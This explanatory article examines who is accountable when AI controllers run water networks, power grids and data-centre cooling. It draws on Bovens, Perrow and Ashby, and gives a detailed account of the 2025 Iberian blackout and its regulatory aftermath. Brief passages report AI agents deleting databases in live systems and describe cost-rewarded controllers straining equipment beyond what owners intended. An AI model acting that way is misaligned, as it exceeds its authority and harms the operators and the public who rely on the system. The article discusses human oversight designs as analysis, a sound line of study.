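# Who is accountable when an AI runs a system that its human operators do not fully understand

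## What accountability means when an AI runs a plant, a network or a fishery

Accountability for AI-run systems concerns who must explain what happened, and who must bear the consequences, when harm results from software running an industrial plant, a supply network or a managed ecosystem. The subject draws on law, moral philosophy and the study of public administration. People have long run things they do not fully understand. Fisheries ministries do not know how many fish are in the sea, and water companies do not know the condition of every pipe. Software that learns its behaviour from data adds a further difficulty, because the people in charge may be unable to predict either the *governed system* (the ecosystem, industrial process or infrastructure being run) or the *controller* (the AI system or fixed rule that issues the operating decisions).

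In an invented case, a water utility has put an AI controller in charge of its pumping stations. One winter night, the controller decides to raise the outlet pressure at one station from 4.2 to 5.1 bar, within the 3.5 to 5.5 bar that the utility's engineers allow. The operator on duty sees the new value on her screen and has sixty seconds to press a button that would keep the old one. The screen gives no reason for the change. The controller has already made about forty changes this shift, all harmless as far as she could tell, and she lets this one through. Within an hour, a cast-iron main splits, flooding a print works and cutting off water to 800 homes. Corrosion had thinned the pipe wall, and nobody had ever measured its thickness.

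Whether the operator is responsible depends on which of at least four senses of the word is meant. *Role responsibility* means the duties attached to a post, whatever its holder can influence. The operator clearly had it, since watching the pumps was her job. *Causal responsibility* concerns how far an actor's conduct determined the outcome. Hers did to some degree, because the main would probably have lasted the night had she pressed the button, but so did the conduct of the engineers who set the upper limit at 5.5 bar, the developers who trained the controller and the managers who never had the pipe inspected. *Moral responsibility* concerns whether someone deserves blame. *Legal responsibility* is whatever a statute, a contract or a court attaches to the event, and it does not always follow blame. A utility may have to compensate the print works under a rule that requires no fault, and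 an operator who deserves some blame may owe no money.

Philosophers since Aristotle have made blame depend on two conditions. Under the *control condition*, a person must have been able to act otherwise. Under the *knowledge condition*, she must have known, or ought to have known, what she was doing and what might come of it. The operator met the control condition, at least in form, because she had the button, the authority to press it and a minute to do so. The case against her fails on the knowledge condition. Nothing on her screen distinguished this change from the forty before it, and she could not have learned about the pipe from any record.

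Her not understanding the change is a weak reason to say she should have held it, because she understood none of the forty. The same policy would have had her hold them all, and the utility's controller would have had no effect. A stronger objection is that ignorance is an excuse only when nobody is at fault for it. Here somebody decided, perhaps months earlier, to give an operator a veto without the information she would need to use it. That person had time, a choice of designs and the chance to ask what the screen would show. If anyone meets both conditions, it is probably that person rather than someone in the control room, although there is a long dispute over "responsibility gaps", which concerns whether such a person always exists.

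### An actor and a forum

Even if the operator deserves no blame, she may still have to account for what she did that night. Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 article on European Union institutions, treats accountability as a social relation. An actor, either a person or an organisation, has to explain and justify its conduct to a forum. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

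The seventh element is the one scholars dispute. Some think reporting and debate are enough. Bovens requires at least the possibility of consequences, arguing that without it the actor is only handing over information. The forum does not have to impose the consequences itself. An ombudsman who cannot fine anyone still counts as a forum, because others can act on the findings, and bad publicity may be enough of a consequence.

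This definition excludes transparency and control, which are often mistaken for accountability. If the utility published its pump logs on a website, that would be transparency, which helps a forum but does not create one. The engineers' limit of 5.5 bar is control because it directs the controller in advance, and nobody has to justify anything when the software stays within it. Accountability in Bovens's sense concerns past conduct, although people who expect questions later tend to behave differently beforehand.

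The definition also largely rules out the controller itself as the accountable party. A controller built on a language model might produce a fluent explanation of the pressure change and answer follow-up questions, but it would have no obligation to anyone, and no fine, dismissal or lost reputation would affect it. Its answers are evidence of uncertain quality, and somebody else has to account to the forum. Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, trace some of the confusion to the word "autonomous". Engineers use it for software that runs without a prompt at each step, while philosophers who follow Kant use it for a being that can give itself moral law, which no present AI system can do. A company that attributes a failure to its system's autonomous behaviour leaves out the people who set the permissions, designed the training and approved the deployment.

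### The parties

Five parties recur in cases like this. The *operator* is the person on duty who supervises the controller and can intervene. The *operating organisation* is the company or public body that runs the governed system and uses the controller, here the utility; the EU AI Act calls it the "deployer". The *provider* develops or supplies the controller. The *regulator* sets conditions for the operation and can investigate it. Those harmed, here the print works and the eight hundred households, have an interest in an explanation and may have a claim to compensation.

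Real installations often involve more companies than that. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) adds the supplier of the control equipment, the system integrator and the managed service provider. (Operational technology is the hardware and software that runs physical processes.) Nine security agencies from seven countries wrote the guidance, including CISA, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. They ask owners to settle each company's role explicitly, partly to avoid confusion over responsibility after an incident.

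A party can be the actor in one relation and the forum in another. The operator explains herself to her manager, and the manager to the board. The utility answers to the regulator and to the courts, which may apply quite different standards. Bovens calls this the problem of many eyes. A court asks whether the utility broke a legal duty, for example, while an engineers' professional body would ask whether its members did competent work.

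Forums face the reverse difficulty, the problem of many hands, when so many people have contributed to an outcome that an outsider cannot tell who did what. Bovens describes four ways to deal with it. A forum can hold the organisation to account as a single body. It can call on the person at the top, who answers for everyone and then deals with subordinates internally. It can pick any member to answer for the whole organisation, which conflicts with ordinary ideas of guilt. Or it can judge individuals by their actual contribution instead of their formal position, which Bovens considers the most morally adequate approach.

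An opaque controller complicates that ranking. A forum can judge individuals by their contributions only if it can establish what those contributions were. For the burst main, that means tracing the causes through the controller's choice of 5.1 bar, which perhaps nobody can reconstruct. The forum can hold the utility as a whole to account without reconstructing that choice. This strategy is arguably cruder in moral terms, but it becomes the more workable one. Its drawback is that the people who made the decisive choices may never have to explain them.

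Medsker and Virmani go further. They argue that finding fault assumes human agents, sequential decisions and traceable causes, and that AI agents violate all three assumptions at once. The pumping station supports a more modest claim. The sequence there is simple (one command, one rise in pressure, one broken pipe), and the physical cause is clear once someone digs up the main. The supervisor also had a full minute to respond, although Medsker and Virmani say autonomous systems act too fast for their supervisors. Only the assumption of a human agent fails, because no human chose the value. Their description may fit better where many software agents act on each other's output.

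### Not knowing the controller, and not knowing the pipe

The operator did not know why the controller's target was 5.1 bar or how much pressure the pipe could withstand. If the screen had displayed a full explanation, that electricity was cheap at that hour and the controller was filling a reservoir before the morning peak, she would have been reassured and the main would still have burst. She could have refused the change without understanding the software at all if the utility had surveyed its mains.

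CISA warns that predictive models, deep learning systems and large language models often operate opaquely, which makes errors hard to diagnose and decisions hard to audit. The agencies recommend tools that make a model's decisions easier for people to understand, but they call it an open question whether such tools are adequate for industrial settings. Operators may also not fully understand the system being controlled, which is an older problem that can arise without AI. In a fishery, the rule that sets the catch may be a formula that any official can check by hand, while the size of the stock remains an estimate.

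The distinction matters for accountability because a different party could have filled each gap in knowledge. The provider is usually best placed to explain the controller, but only the utility could have inspected its own pipes. A forum that treats the whole case as a failure of "explainable AI" will question the wrong company.

The controller and the system it runs also affect each other. A controller can lose accuracy when someone alters the production process on which it learned. Controllers can also make the system less predictable. RAND's *AI and the Future of the U.S. Electric Grid* describes thousands of simulations in which researchers raised the number of organisations that used AI to help run a shared power grid. As the number rose, overall performance began to slip. Organisations with AI chose from a much wider range of actions, and those without it struggled to understand these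 actions and respond as the grid began to fluctuate. The finding comes from a working paper and a simulated grid, so it shows how this can happen but not how often it would happen on real grids.

### How far AI already takes the decisions

How pressing this is depends on whether AI in real plants and networks gives advice or exercises direct control. With advice, a person reads the output and decides whether to act on it, while under direct control the output changes the governed system unless somebody intervenes. The burst main was a case of direct control with a veto. If the controller had only recommended 5.1 bar, the operator would have typed in the value herself. She would have known no more about the pipe, but a forum would find it much easier to name her as the person who decided.

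There is good evidence that AI is used to advise human operators. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the organisation that runs most of the Texas grid, presents machine learning as decision support that gives its control-room staff insights and recommendations in real time. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) describes much the same pattern across infrastructure generally, with AI used for monitoring, predictive maintenance and decision support.

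CISA sorts AI uses by their distance from the physical process, and most of its examples are predictive or advisory too, such as models that spot early signs of a fault, forecast maintenance or make recommendations to operators. The exception is the small pre-trained models that some modern industrial controllers run, close to the machinery, to balance loads or keep a process in a known safe state. The list mixes established uses with potential ones, so it doesn't show how common any of them is. In voluntary guidance, the agencies advise owners to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, and add that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions".

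There is less evidence of direct control, and it is scattered. RAND says that AI has started to adjust heating and cooling in commercial and industrial buildings and to shift electricity use to cheaper hours. In a model of one very cold week in Europe, the building controls more than doubled energy reserves and cut average costs by around 10 percent. These systems act without asking for approval, but they manage customers' energy use and do not run the grid. RAND also says that grid operators have begun to use AI to isolate faults, which is direct control only if the software opens the breakers itself. Sharma and Pursiainen propose full automation for tasks such as balancing loads within milliseconds, where people are too slow, but they do not survey where it is already used. In computing infrastructure, Medsker and Virmani report agents deleting databases in live systems, though theirs is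 an opinion article.

The boldest claims date from the second half of 2026. In *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first*, Lee (2026) writes that factories, electric grids and data centres are moving AI from supporting roles into the control loop, and that some organisations are exploring AI agents for battery, solar and wind farms and for mining. Lee runs Dragos, a company that sells security for industrial systems, and he gives no count of such deployments. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, a December paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, find that US infrastructure sectors increasingly rely on AI for their core operations. They expect AI to displace human labour gradually and to leave people fewer opportunities to intervene in real time or reverse course. Reliance here can include heavy dependence on advice,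 so the finding does not show how many AI controllers act on their own.

This does not show that direct control is rare. Companies have commercial and security reasons to keep quiet about how they run their plants, and even the owner of a purchased device may not know that it contains a model. That is presumably why CISA tells owners to demand that vendors disclose the AI in their products.

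## Why the people in charge cannot fully model the system

A model is whatever lets the person in charge of a plant or a fishery predict how it will respond to an action. It may be a set of equations, a simulation, or an experienced operator's sense of what the machinery will do next. The water utility had a model of its pumps but not of its corroded pipes, and a survey could have closed that gap. Other gaps are harder to close because they come from how the parts of a system interact.

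Feedback is much of the reason operators cannot fully model a system. In a feedback loop, an action alters the conditions that prompted it, and a delay can turn a sensible correction into a new disturbance. Suppose a reservoir stands 10 centimetres above its target, and every hour an operator drains or adds exactly the difference she sees on her gauge. She reaches the target within an hour if the reading is current, but if it is an hour old, she keeps draining after the excess has gone and later keeps filling after the shortage has gone. The hourly level relative to the target is then +10, +10, 0, −10, −10, 0, +10 centimetres, and the cycle repeats indefinitely. She could calculate this if she knew about the delay, but real systems have many such loops, with delays that change.

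Operators cannot directly observe some of the quantities that matter, such as the size of the stock in a tuna fishery. Different hidden states can produce the same readings and later lead to very different results. When companies own neighbouring parts of a system, each knows its own equipment but seldom has a duty to model its neighbour's, so nobody may be responsible for predicting how the parts interact. Any model based on past records, whether an engineer's experience or a trained network, is least reliable in conditions the system has never encountered.

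### Accidents as a property of the system

The sociologist Charles Perrow built a theory of accidents on these difficulties in *Normal Accidents* (1984), which he wrote after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve had stuck open, but its indicator light in the control room went out as if the valve had closed, because the light tracked the command to the valve rather than the valve's position. The operators misread the state of the reactor and cut back the emergency cooling.

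Perrow sorted technologies by two properties. *Interactive complexity* means that parts can affect each other in sequences that nobody planned and the people on duty cannot see or quickly understand. *Tight coupling* means that steps follow each other fast and in a fixed order, with little time to stop and think. He argued that in a system with both properties, several small failures will eventually combine into an accident that nobody foresaw. He called such accidents "normal" because they result from the system's design, although they may be rare. Extra safety devices offer only partial protection because each one adds more parts and interactions.

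Perrow also thought that no organisation could be well suited to running such a system, because complexity calls for people on the spot who are free to improvise, while tight coupling calls for central control and strict procedure. So blaming the operator is usually a mistake, and the people to question are those who chose to build the system and keep it running. Perrow said that society should give up some technologies, including nuclear power.

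Researchers at Berkeley, chiefly Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, responded with examples of organisations that should have failed by this reasoning but seldom did. They studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a Californian electricity grid. These "high-reliability organisations" trained constantly, kept spare people and equipment, and rewarded staff for reporting their own errors. They also avoided Perrow's dilemma in practice by changing who made decisions. Senior staff decided in quiet periods, and when the pace rose, authority passed to whoever knew most about the problem.

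The two sides disagree more about what a good safety record proves than about the facts. Perrow's theory is hard to refute because it allows for decades without an accident, and the Berkeley group chose organisations because they had done well. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Scott Sagan tested both accounts against the history of American nuclear weapons. He found a series of close calls that the organisations had failed to learn from, and mostly agreed with Perrow. Neither side assumes anyone has a complete model of the system. High-reliability organisations manage without one because their staff catch small surprises early, which takes frequent practice and a way to alert everyone concerned. Both are much harder when a system belongs to dozens of companies.

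### How much control a limited set of responses can give

W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and a founder of cybernetics (the study of control and communication in machines and living things), set out his *law of requisite variety* in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). According to this law, the number of different responses available to a controller limits what it can achieve.

Suppose eight possible disturbances raise the pressure in a pipe by 0 to 7 steps above target, and a controller has four responses, which lower it by 0, 2, 4 or 6 steps. The controller's best policy is to use the largest response that doesn't exceed the disturbance, so it answers a disturbance of 5 with a response of 4. The pressure then ends up either on target or one step above it. No policy can reduce those two outcomes to one, because at least two of the eight disturbances must share a response, and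 different disturbances give different results under the same response. In any such system, the number of distinguishable outcomes is at least the number of disturbances divided by the number of responses, here 8 ÷ 4 = 2. In bits, three bits of disturbance minus two bits of response leave at least one bit of variation in the outcome.

The proof depends on the condition about different results. A large storage tank violates that condition because it absorbs many disturbances without any response. Adding slack of this kind is often a cheaper way to make a system safer than building a more sophisticated controller. The four responses are also useless to someone who can't tell the disturbances apart. For the same reason, the veto at the pumping station was of little use, even though it could cancel any command.

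Ashby returned to the subject in a 1970 paper with Roger Conant, *Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system*, whose title became a slogan. In the paper, a regulator observes a system's state and chooses a response, and the state and response together determine the outcome. A good regulator makes outcomes as predictable as possible, as measured by entropy, which is zero when the outcome is always the same. If a regulator sometimes gives one response to a state and sometimes another, and the outcomes differ, it could always lower the entropy by choosing one of those responses more often. An optimal regulator's responses to a given state must therefore all lead to the same outcome. Since one response is enough, the simplest optimal regulator gives exactly one to each state.

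In the theorem, "model" means only that one-to-one or many-to-one rule. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, criticized the theorem in *Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem* (2021). A regulator that does the same thing in every state satisfies the definition if that happens to be best, though nobody would say it contains a model of anything. The regulator also sees the whole state, so it never has to infer what is hidden. Low entropy doesn't make results good either, since a plant that explodes every time is perfectly predictable. Wentworth offered a stronger version, in which the regulator has to compress its observations before it learns which task it will face. If the range of possible tasks is wide enough, it must keep all the information in those observations about the hidden state, which is much closer to the ordinary meaning of "model".

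Even the stronger version concerns only the regulator. If an AI controller does hold a model of the pumps, the model is in its parameters, and neither proof shows that the operator can read it or has a copy. So a controller may regulate well for years while its operator has no usable model of the governed system. Ashby's law suggests that this gap will often widen as controllers improve, because a controller that copes with more disturbances has to distinguish more of them and vary its responses more. A good record is evidence about the conditions so far, but it does little to help the operator recognise when those conditions no longer hold.

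### The Iberian blackout

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost their entire electricity supply. More than 50 million people lost power, for up to 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in parts of Spain, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*. The investigators' explanation involves no AI, but every kind of ignorance described above played some part in the blackout, and the dispute over who is accountable continues.

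The trouble was too much voltage. Alternating-current grids carry *reactive power*, which does no useful work but moves back and forth between the lines and the equipment on them. Where equipment absorbs it, voltage falls; where there is a surplus, voltage rises. Lightly loaded lines produce a surplus. High voltages are therefore most common on days like this one, as UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) explains, when local solar panels meet much of the demand and leave the long-distance lines with little to carry. (UKERC is the UK Energy Research Centre.)

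In the half hour before the collapse, power on the grid twice began to swing back and forth. Control-room staff in Spain and France damped the swings by cutting exports and reconnecting lines, as they had agreed in advance, but these steps also raised the voltage. During the low points of the swings, staff had disconnected some *shunt reactors*, large coils that absorb reactive power. In Spain, where people switch these by hand, only about 58 percent of their capacity was connected at 12:32, according to the *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's electricity transmission companies. The collapse then took less than a minute and a half.

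| Local time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03–12:08 | First oscillation, mainly in Spain and Portugal |
| 12:19–12:22 | Second oscillation, across continental Europe |
| 12:32:00 | Voltages start rising at many points in Spain |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, taking 355 MW of generation with it |
| 12:33:16 | Plants near Badajoz disconnect (727 MW) |
| 12:33:17–12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in several provinces disconnect (928 MW) |
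| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France, a direct-current line, disconnects |

A feedback loop drove the cascade. Most Spanish wind and solar plants ran at a *fixed power factor*, absorbing reactive power in proportion to the electricity they produced, regardless of voltage. If such plants absorb one unit of reactive power for every five units of output (an illustrative ratio), a 500 MW fall in production leaves another 100 units of reactive power on the grid. Large renewable plants did cut their output by about 500 MW in the first minute, and voltage rose. Protective relays then began disconnecting plants where the voltage was too high. Each disconnection ended that plant's absorption of reactive power, which raised the voltage at the next plant's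 relay.

Emergency systems automatically disconnected customers, as their designers had intended. But the designers had prepared for a shortage of generation, where cutting demand restores the balance. Disconnecting customers was useless against excess voltage and, if anything, reduced the load on the lines further. In Ashby's terms, the defence plans had no response for this disturbance.

A relay that trips at a set voltage is about as transparent as a controller can be. Although anyone with a list of the settings could have predicted what each relay would do, nobody had predicted their combined effect. This is close to the kind of accident Perrow described, including the safety devices that helped spread it, although his 1984 chart placed power grids among tightly coupled systems with fairly simple interactions.

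### Many causes, and a panel that assigns no blame

ENTSO-E set up an expert panel two weeks after the blackout, as EU rules require. Its 49 members came from grid companies, regional coordination centres and regulators. Two experts from unaffected companies, in Austria and Hungary, led the panel. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) lists one member from Red Eléctrica, the company that runs Spain's high-voltage grid, and three from the CNMC, the Spanish regulator. The panel published its 472-page final report on 20 March 2026.

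The panel found no single root cause. Besides the fixed power factor and the hand-operated reactors, it blamed a thin safety margin. Spanish rules let voltage on the 400-kilovolt grid reach 435 kilovolts at times, while some plants had to stay connected only up to that same value. Several conventional power stations absorbed less reactive power than the rules required, and the rules set no financial consequence for this. Many relays had settings that broke the requirements. Rooftop solar systems also disconnected, and no grid company could see how many at the time. The panel's simulations showed that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade. More inertia, the steadying effect of heavy spinning generators, would not have kept Iberia synchronized with the rest of Europe.

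Even after ten months, the account of the Iberian blackout is incomplete. The panel could not say why some generators disconnected, because the owners said they had no fault recordings, according to passages reproduced in WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal’* (2026). Clocks at different sites did not agree closely enough to establish the order of events, and the grid company could not observe parts of the system. Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* reports that the panel had found it much harder to get good data in Spain than in Portugal or France, and names distributors and generating companies as the source of the difficulty. The companies that held the evidence were also companies that a regulator might later punish, though missing recordings don't prove that anyone hid anything.

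The danger of high voltage in Spain was foreseeable, even if the particular sequence that led to the blackout may not have been. ENTSO-E describes the blackout as the "first of its kind", and no earlier one in continental Europe had involved a cascade of overvoltage disconnections, but high voltage was already a familiar problem. EPRI, an American research institute for the power industry, describes persistent overvoltage in Spain that frequently caused disconnections. The Energy Policy Research Group at Cambridge (EPRG, 2026) calls the voltage rise "not unexpected" in its slides and points out that only ten conventional plants were providing dynamic voltage support, few of them in the south. According to UKERC, Red Eléctrica had already noticed that renewable plants ought to help control voltage and was waiting for regulatory approval to change the rule. This weakens ignorance as an excuse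 for almost everyone involved, including regulators.

The panel's presentation states that it does not allocate liability or responsibility and leaves both to the national authorities. Such a rule makes sense because engineers speak more freely when their answers cannot be used to punish them. The panel could ask for explanations and judge the engineering, but others had to impose any consequences, and all sides could then quote the findings that suited them.

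### Red Eléctrica, the generating companies and the regulator

Red Eléctrica has blamed the power stations from the start. In June 2025 it reported that generators had disconnected when they should have stayed on, and that conventional plants had not controlled voltage as the rules required. It said it had planned the day correctly, assuming that every plant would meet its obligations. When the panel published its final report, Red Eléctrica (2026) announced that it "did not fail" and that nothing in its conduct had caused the blackout. It stressed the panel's finding that the grid would have survived if the conventional plants had absorbed more reactive power.

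According to apd.cat's *Blackout of 28-A*, the generating companies answered that Red Eléctrica had left available resources unused. They also said it had ordered too little voltage-control capacity and spread it badly across the country. The Citizen's *‘Perfect storm’ behind 2025 Iberia blackout* (2026) reports that the panel made a similar criticism, that real-time monitoring was lacking and no alarm was raised as voltages neared critical levels.

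These positions are largely compatible. If the grid would have survived had the power stations performed better, and would also have survived with a larger or better-placed reserve, then both sides' conduct affected the outcome. Neither side clears itself by proving that the other contributed, though how to divide causal responsibility among several contributors is a separate problem.

Red Eléctrica's best argument is that the blackout went far beyond what it was required to plan for. European grids must satisfy the *N-1 criterion*, meaning that they must survive the loss of any single element. By Red Eléctrica's count, at least nine generators disconnected wrongly on 28 April, which makes the event an "N-9". The argument is stronger on compliance than on risk, because it treats the nine disconnections as independent. If each plant had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of disconnecting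 wrongly in a given minute, all nine would do so together about once in 10²⁷ minutes. They disconnected together because each disconnection raised the voltage for the other plants. *The Iberian Blackout* (2025), a technical paper on detecting such cascades, shows why the usual checks missed this. They measure voltages on the transmission grid but leave out the relay thresholds inside the plants, so Red Eléctrica could pass every required test even though none covered the mechanism that brought the grid down.

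The regulator has acted without settling who caused the blackout. In March 2026 CNMC (2026) published recommendations and noted that rules and mechanisms to safeguard supply had existed on the day of the blackout. It also called for a precise division of responsibilities where several producers share one connection to the grid. On 17 April it opened a first batch of twenty proceedings. According to Telecinco's *Red Eléctrica se enfrenta a una sanción de hasta 60 millones* (2026), CNMC accuses Red Eléctrica of a "very serious" infringement over how it scheduled generation on the day of the blackout, which carries a fine of up to 60 million euros. The other nineteen proceedings concern alleged "serious" infringements at plants belonging to Iberdrola, Endesa, Naturgy, Repsol and another company. A week later CNMC (2026) announced more cases and repeated that they did not in themselves attribute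 the blackout to the companies. Some of the cases concern conduct on other days.

The CNMC is pursuing breaches of role responsibility. A plant that failed to absorb its share of reactive power broke a duty, whether or not absorbing it would have prevented the blackout. That makes the cases easier to prove, especially with so many fault recordings missing, but even convictions in every case would not establish who caused the blackout. The CNMC's own position is also somewhat awkward, because it helped supervise the rules it is now accusing others of breaking, and it says the breaches went on for prolonged periods.

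No final fine had become public by early December 2026. El Español's *La CNMC ya tiene cuantificadas las primeras sanciones por el apagón* (2026), citing unnamed sources, reported more than sixty proceedings, three of them for very serious infringements. It also reported that the CNMC had calculated its first proposed fines, which were still provisional. These were for minor infringements, which carry a maximum fine of 600,000 euros. In October, the CNMC expected to close about fifty cases in March 2027 and to leave Red Eléctrica's until last, according to Qué!'s *Las multas de la CNMC por el gran apagón eléctrico* (2026). Red Eléctrica, the company at the centre of the dispute, may therefore still be waiting for a decision nearly two years after the blackout.

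### What an AI controller would add

Automation would probably have helped on 28 April. The panel recommended automatic switching of shunt reactors, because people could not reconnect them in the time available. This does not require AI, since a device that connects a reactor when voltage passes a threshold follows a rule that anyone can read. A learned controller would be justified only if it coordinated reactors, power stations and lines better than a set of such rules.

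An AI controller would also have shared most of the human operators' blind spots. Red Eléctrica could not see many of the rooftop panels or the relay settings inside private plants, so a controller using its data could not have detected them either. The controller would have learned about high voltage from Spanish records, but those records contained no cascade like this one. Its developers could have simulated one, but only if they had thought to include the relays.

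The clearest difference in accountability between human planners and an AI controller concerns the day's schedule, the subject of the most serious proceeding. Red Eléctrica's planners assumed that every power station would follow the rules. They stated that assumption, so the CNMC can ask whether it was justified after years of voltage problems. A controller trained on those years might have learned that some plants underperform and scheduled extra capacity. If its developers had rewarded it mainly for low cost, it might have scheduled less. In either case, the regulator would have no written assumption to challenge. It would have to ask Red Eléctrica why it had trusted the controller with the schedule, and ask the provider what the controller had learned about the plants.

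Learned controllers inside the power stations would make the investigation even harder. The panel could compare a relay's setting with the legal requirement because both were numbers. To work out how dozens of learned controllers had reacted to one another, it would need the exact version of each and the data each had received. The owners would have to supply these, and in 2025 they often could not produce a fault recording. RAND's simulated grid suggests that such interactions could also cause disturbances.

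## How operating authority is handed to an AI

The relays that disconnected Spain's wind and solar plants followed settings that somebody had chosen, and investigators could compare those settings with the rules. An organisation that gives a learned controller authority over its plant makes choices of the same kind, but they can be harder to find. Some are in a contract or a configuration file, and some nobody made deliberately. Since the controller cannot account for itself, a forum has to find the people who made those choices or should have made them.

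### The parts of a delegation

A complete delegation has five parts. The *goal* is the result the AI should pursue. The *operating envelope* is the range of states in which it may act without asking, and the actions it may take in them. Its *permissions* are the commands that the surrounding equipment or software will carry out for it. The *conditions for asking* define when it must stop and wait for a person. The *fallback* is the tested way of running the system when somebody switches the AI off or overrules it. Each part also needs approval from a named person who had the power to refuse.

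Suppose the managers of the water utility with the burst main had asked the provider only to cut electricity costs. A controller trained on that goal would strain old pipes whenever doing so saved money. After the burst, the provider could say that it had met the contract, and the managers could reply that any competent supplier knows a water company wants its mains intact. A forum could not easily choose between them, because nobody had decided how much wear on the pipes a given saving was worth, a decision that belonged to the utility as the pipes' owner.

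The envelope states what the controller is allowed to do, but the permissions determine what it is able to do, which may be more. The utility's engineers set an upper limit of 5.5 bar. If the pumps would have accepted a command for 7 bar, only the controller's own software kept it within the limit, and a fault in that software could have caused it to exceed the limit. The engineers could then truthfully say that they had never authorised 7 bar, and the technician who configured the pumps could truthfully say that nobody had asked him to block it.

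Vague rules about when the controller must consult the operator shift decisions from the utility to the provider. If the rule covers "unusual" changes, for example, the provider's developers have to define "unusual", perhaps without realising that they are setting the utility's policy. The operator may have every right to switch the controller off, but if the fallback is untested, nobody knows whether the pumps will run properly without it, and she takes a risk whether she switches it off or leaves it on.

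Naming an owner for each part slightly reduces the problem of many hands, because the forum can call someone who knew the reasons at the time. Being named does not prove that the owner is to blame.

### Four ways to share a decision

Delegations also differ in what a person has to do before a particular change takes effect.

| Arrangement | Who carries out the change | If nobody responds | Who can explain that change to a forum |
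|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | A person | Nothing changes | The person who followed the advice |
| Action after approval | The controller | Nothing changes | The person who approved it |
| Action unless vetoed | The controller | The change goes ahead | The operator, if she noticed it, and whoever designed the veto |
| Action without review | The controller | The change goes ahead | Whoever approved the delegation |

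An organisation can describe both approval and a veto as human oversight, but an inattentive operator holds up every change if the AI controller needs her approval, and lets every change through if she only has a veto. Under a veto, her silence is also poor evidence that she accepted a change, since she may not have noticed it.

Researchers have graded how much authority people hand to machines since Sheridan and Verplank drew up a ten-level scale for remotely controlled undersea work, as *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) recounts. A well-known later version includes a level at which the machine gives a person limited time to object. Two recent scales for *AI agents*, programs that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks, have no such level.

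*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the role left to the user. At the lowest, the user directs the work and the agent helps on request. At the fourth, the agent consults the user only when it is stuck or needs sign-off for a consequential action. At the fifth, the user can watch but has no control except an emergency off-switch. The scale in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) runs from observing to proposing, then acting after approval, and finally acting alone within a "bounded authority envelope". The pumping controller would probably count as acting alone, but that label would not show that the operator had a minute to object.

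At the top of the second scale, an agent may also delegate limited authority to other agents. Somebody has to approve the rules for this delegation, because individually safe limits may be unsafe in combination. For example, if a controller may change a plant's power demand by up to 100 kilowatts and gives three subordinate agents a limit of 60 kilowatts each, they can change demand by a total of 180 kilowatts without any of them exceeding its limit.

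Both works separate what an agent can do from how independently it may do it. Feng and colleagues call the first *agency* and the second *autonomy*. A program that can use only a calculator but runs all day unsupervised has little agency but a lot of autonomy. They argue that developers choose a system's level of autonomy and that its capabilities don't determine it. People often make that choice to save work.

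### Google's data centres

In 2016 Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind built software that recommended settings for the cooling equipment in Google's data centres, and managers decided whether to follow them. MIT Technology Review (2018) reported savings of around 40 percent in the cooling systems at this stage, which is Google's own figure. In August 2018 Google announced that the software now controlled the equipment directly at several sites.

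Data-centre operators suggested letting Google's AI control the cooling directly, as Gamble and Gao explained in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (2018). The operators had learned some better practices from the software, but carrying out its recommendations took too much effort and supervision. Google removed the human step to save that work, but the step may still have been useful. Gamble and Gao do not say how often operators had rejected a recommendation, which would indicate how much protection Google gave up.

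Every five minutes, the software reads thousands of sensors and predicts how different combinations of settings will affect energy use. It discards low-confidence settings and checks the rest against the data-centre operators' limits. The local control system then checks the chosen settings against its own limits before applying them. Operators can exit AI control at any time, which returns the plant to its ordinary rules. If the AI breaks a safety limit, the system automatically switches to a neutral state.

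In Google's description, the goal, envelope, permissions and fallback were therefore explicit. Google did not name who approved them, which is normal for a public announcement. It had deliberately kept the software within a narrow range and accepted smaller savings, but Gamble and Gao expected to widen that range as the technology matured. Naming the approver would matter most for that change, because widening the range delegates new authority even if the software stays the same, and whoever approves it has evidence only from inside the old range.

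Google reported that cooling was 12 percent more efficient than before AI control at first, and about 30 percent more efficient after nine months. The reported gain was larger when the software only gave advice, but this does not show that direct control worked less well, because the baselines may differ and the software had tighter limits under direct control.

### Writing down the limits for two buildings

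DeepMind and Google later worked with the building-equipment company Trane to test a similar controller outside their own premises, on a university campus and in a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. The controller used reinforcement learning, in which software learns from the results of its actions which ones earn a reward, here lower energy use. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) gives an unusually frank account of how hard it was to define an operating envelope.

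The controller had to respect 59 limits on its own actions and 24 on the resulting sensor readings. Facility managers could easily judge whether a given situation was acceptable, but they had never had to list every unacceptable situation in advance, let alone in mathematical form. Some combinations of limits left the controller with no permitted action at all. Others were so tight that Trane's existing rule-based controller broke them too. The developers and Trane spent considerable time revising the limits, so the managers did not set them alone.

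The developers could guarantee the limits on actions, because the software considered only settings that satisfied them. Limits on later sensor readings depended on a prediction. The controller used a group of neural networks and kept an action only if

*predicted reading + α × disagreement between the networks ≤ limit*.

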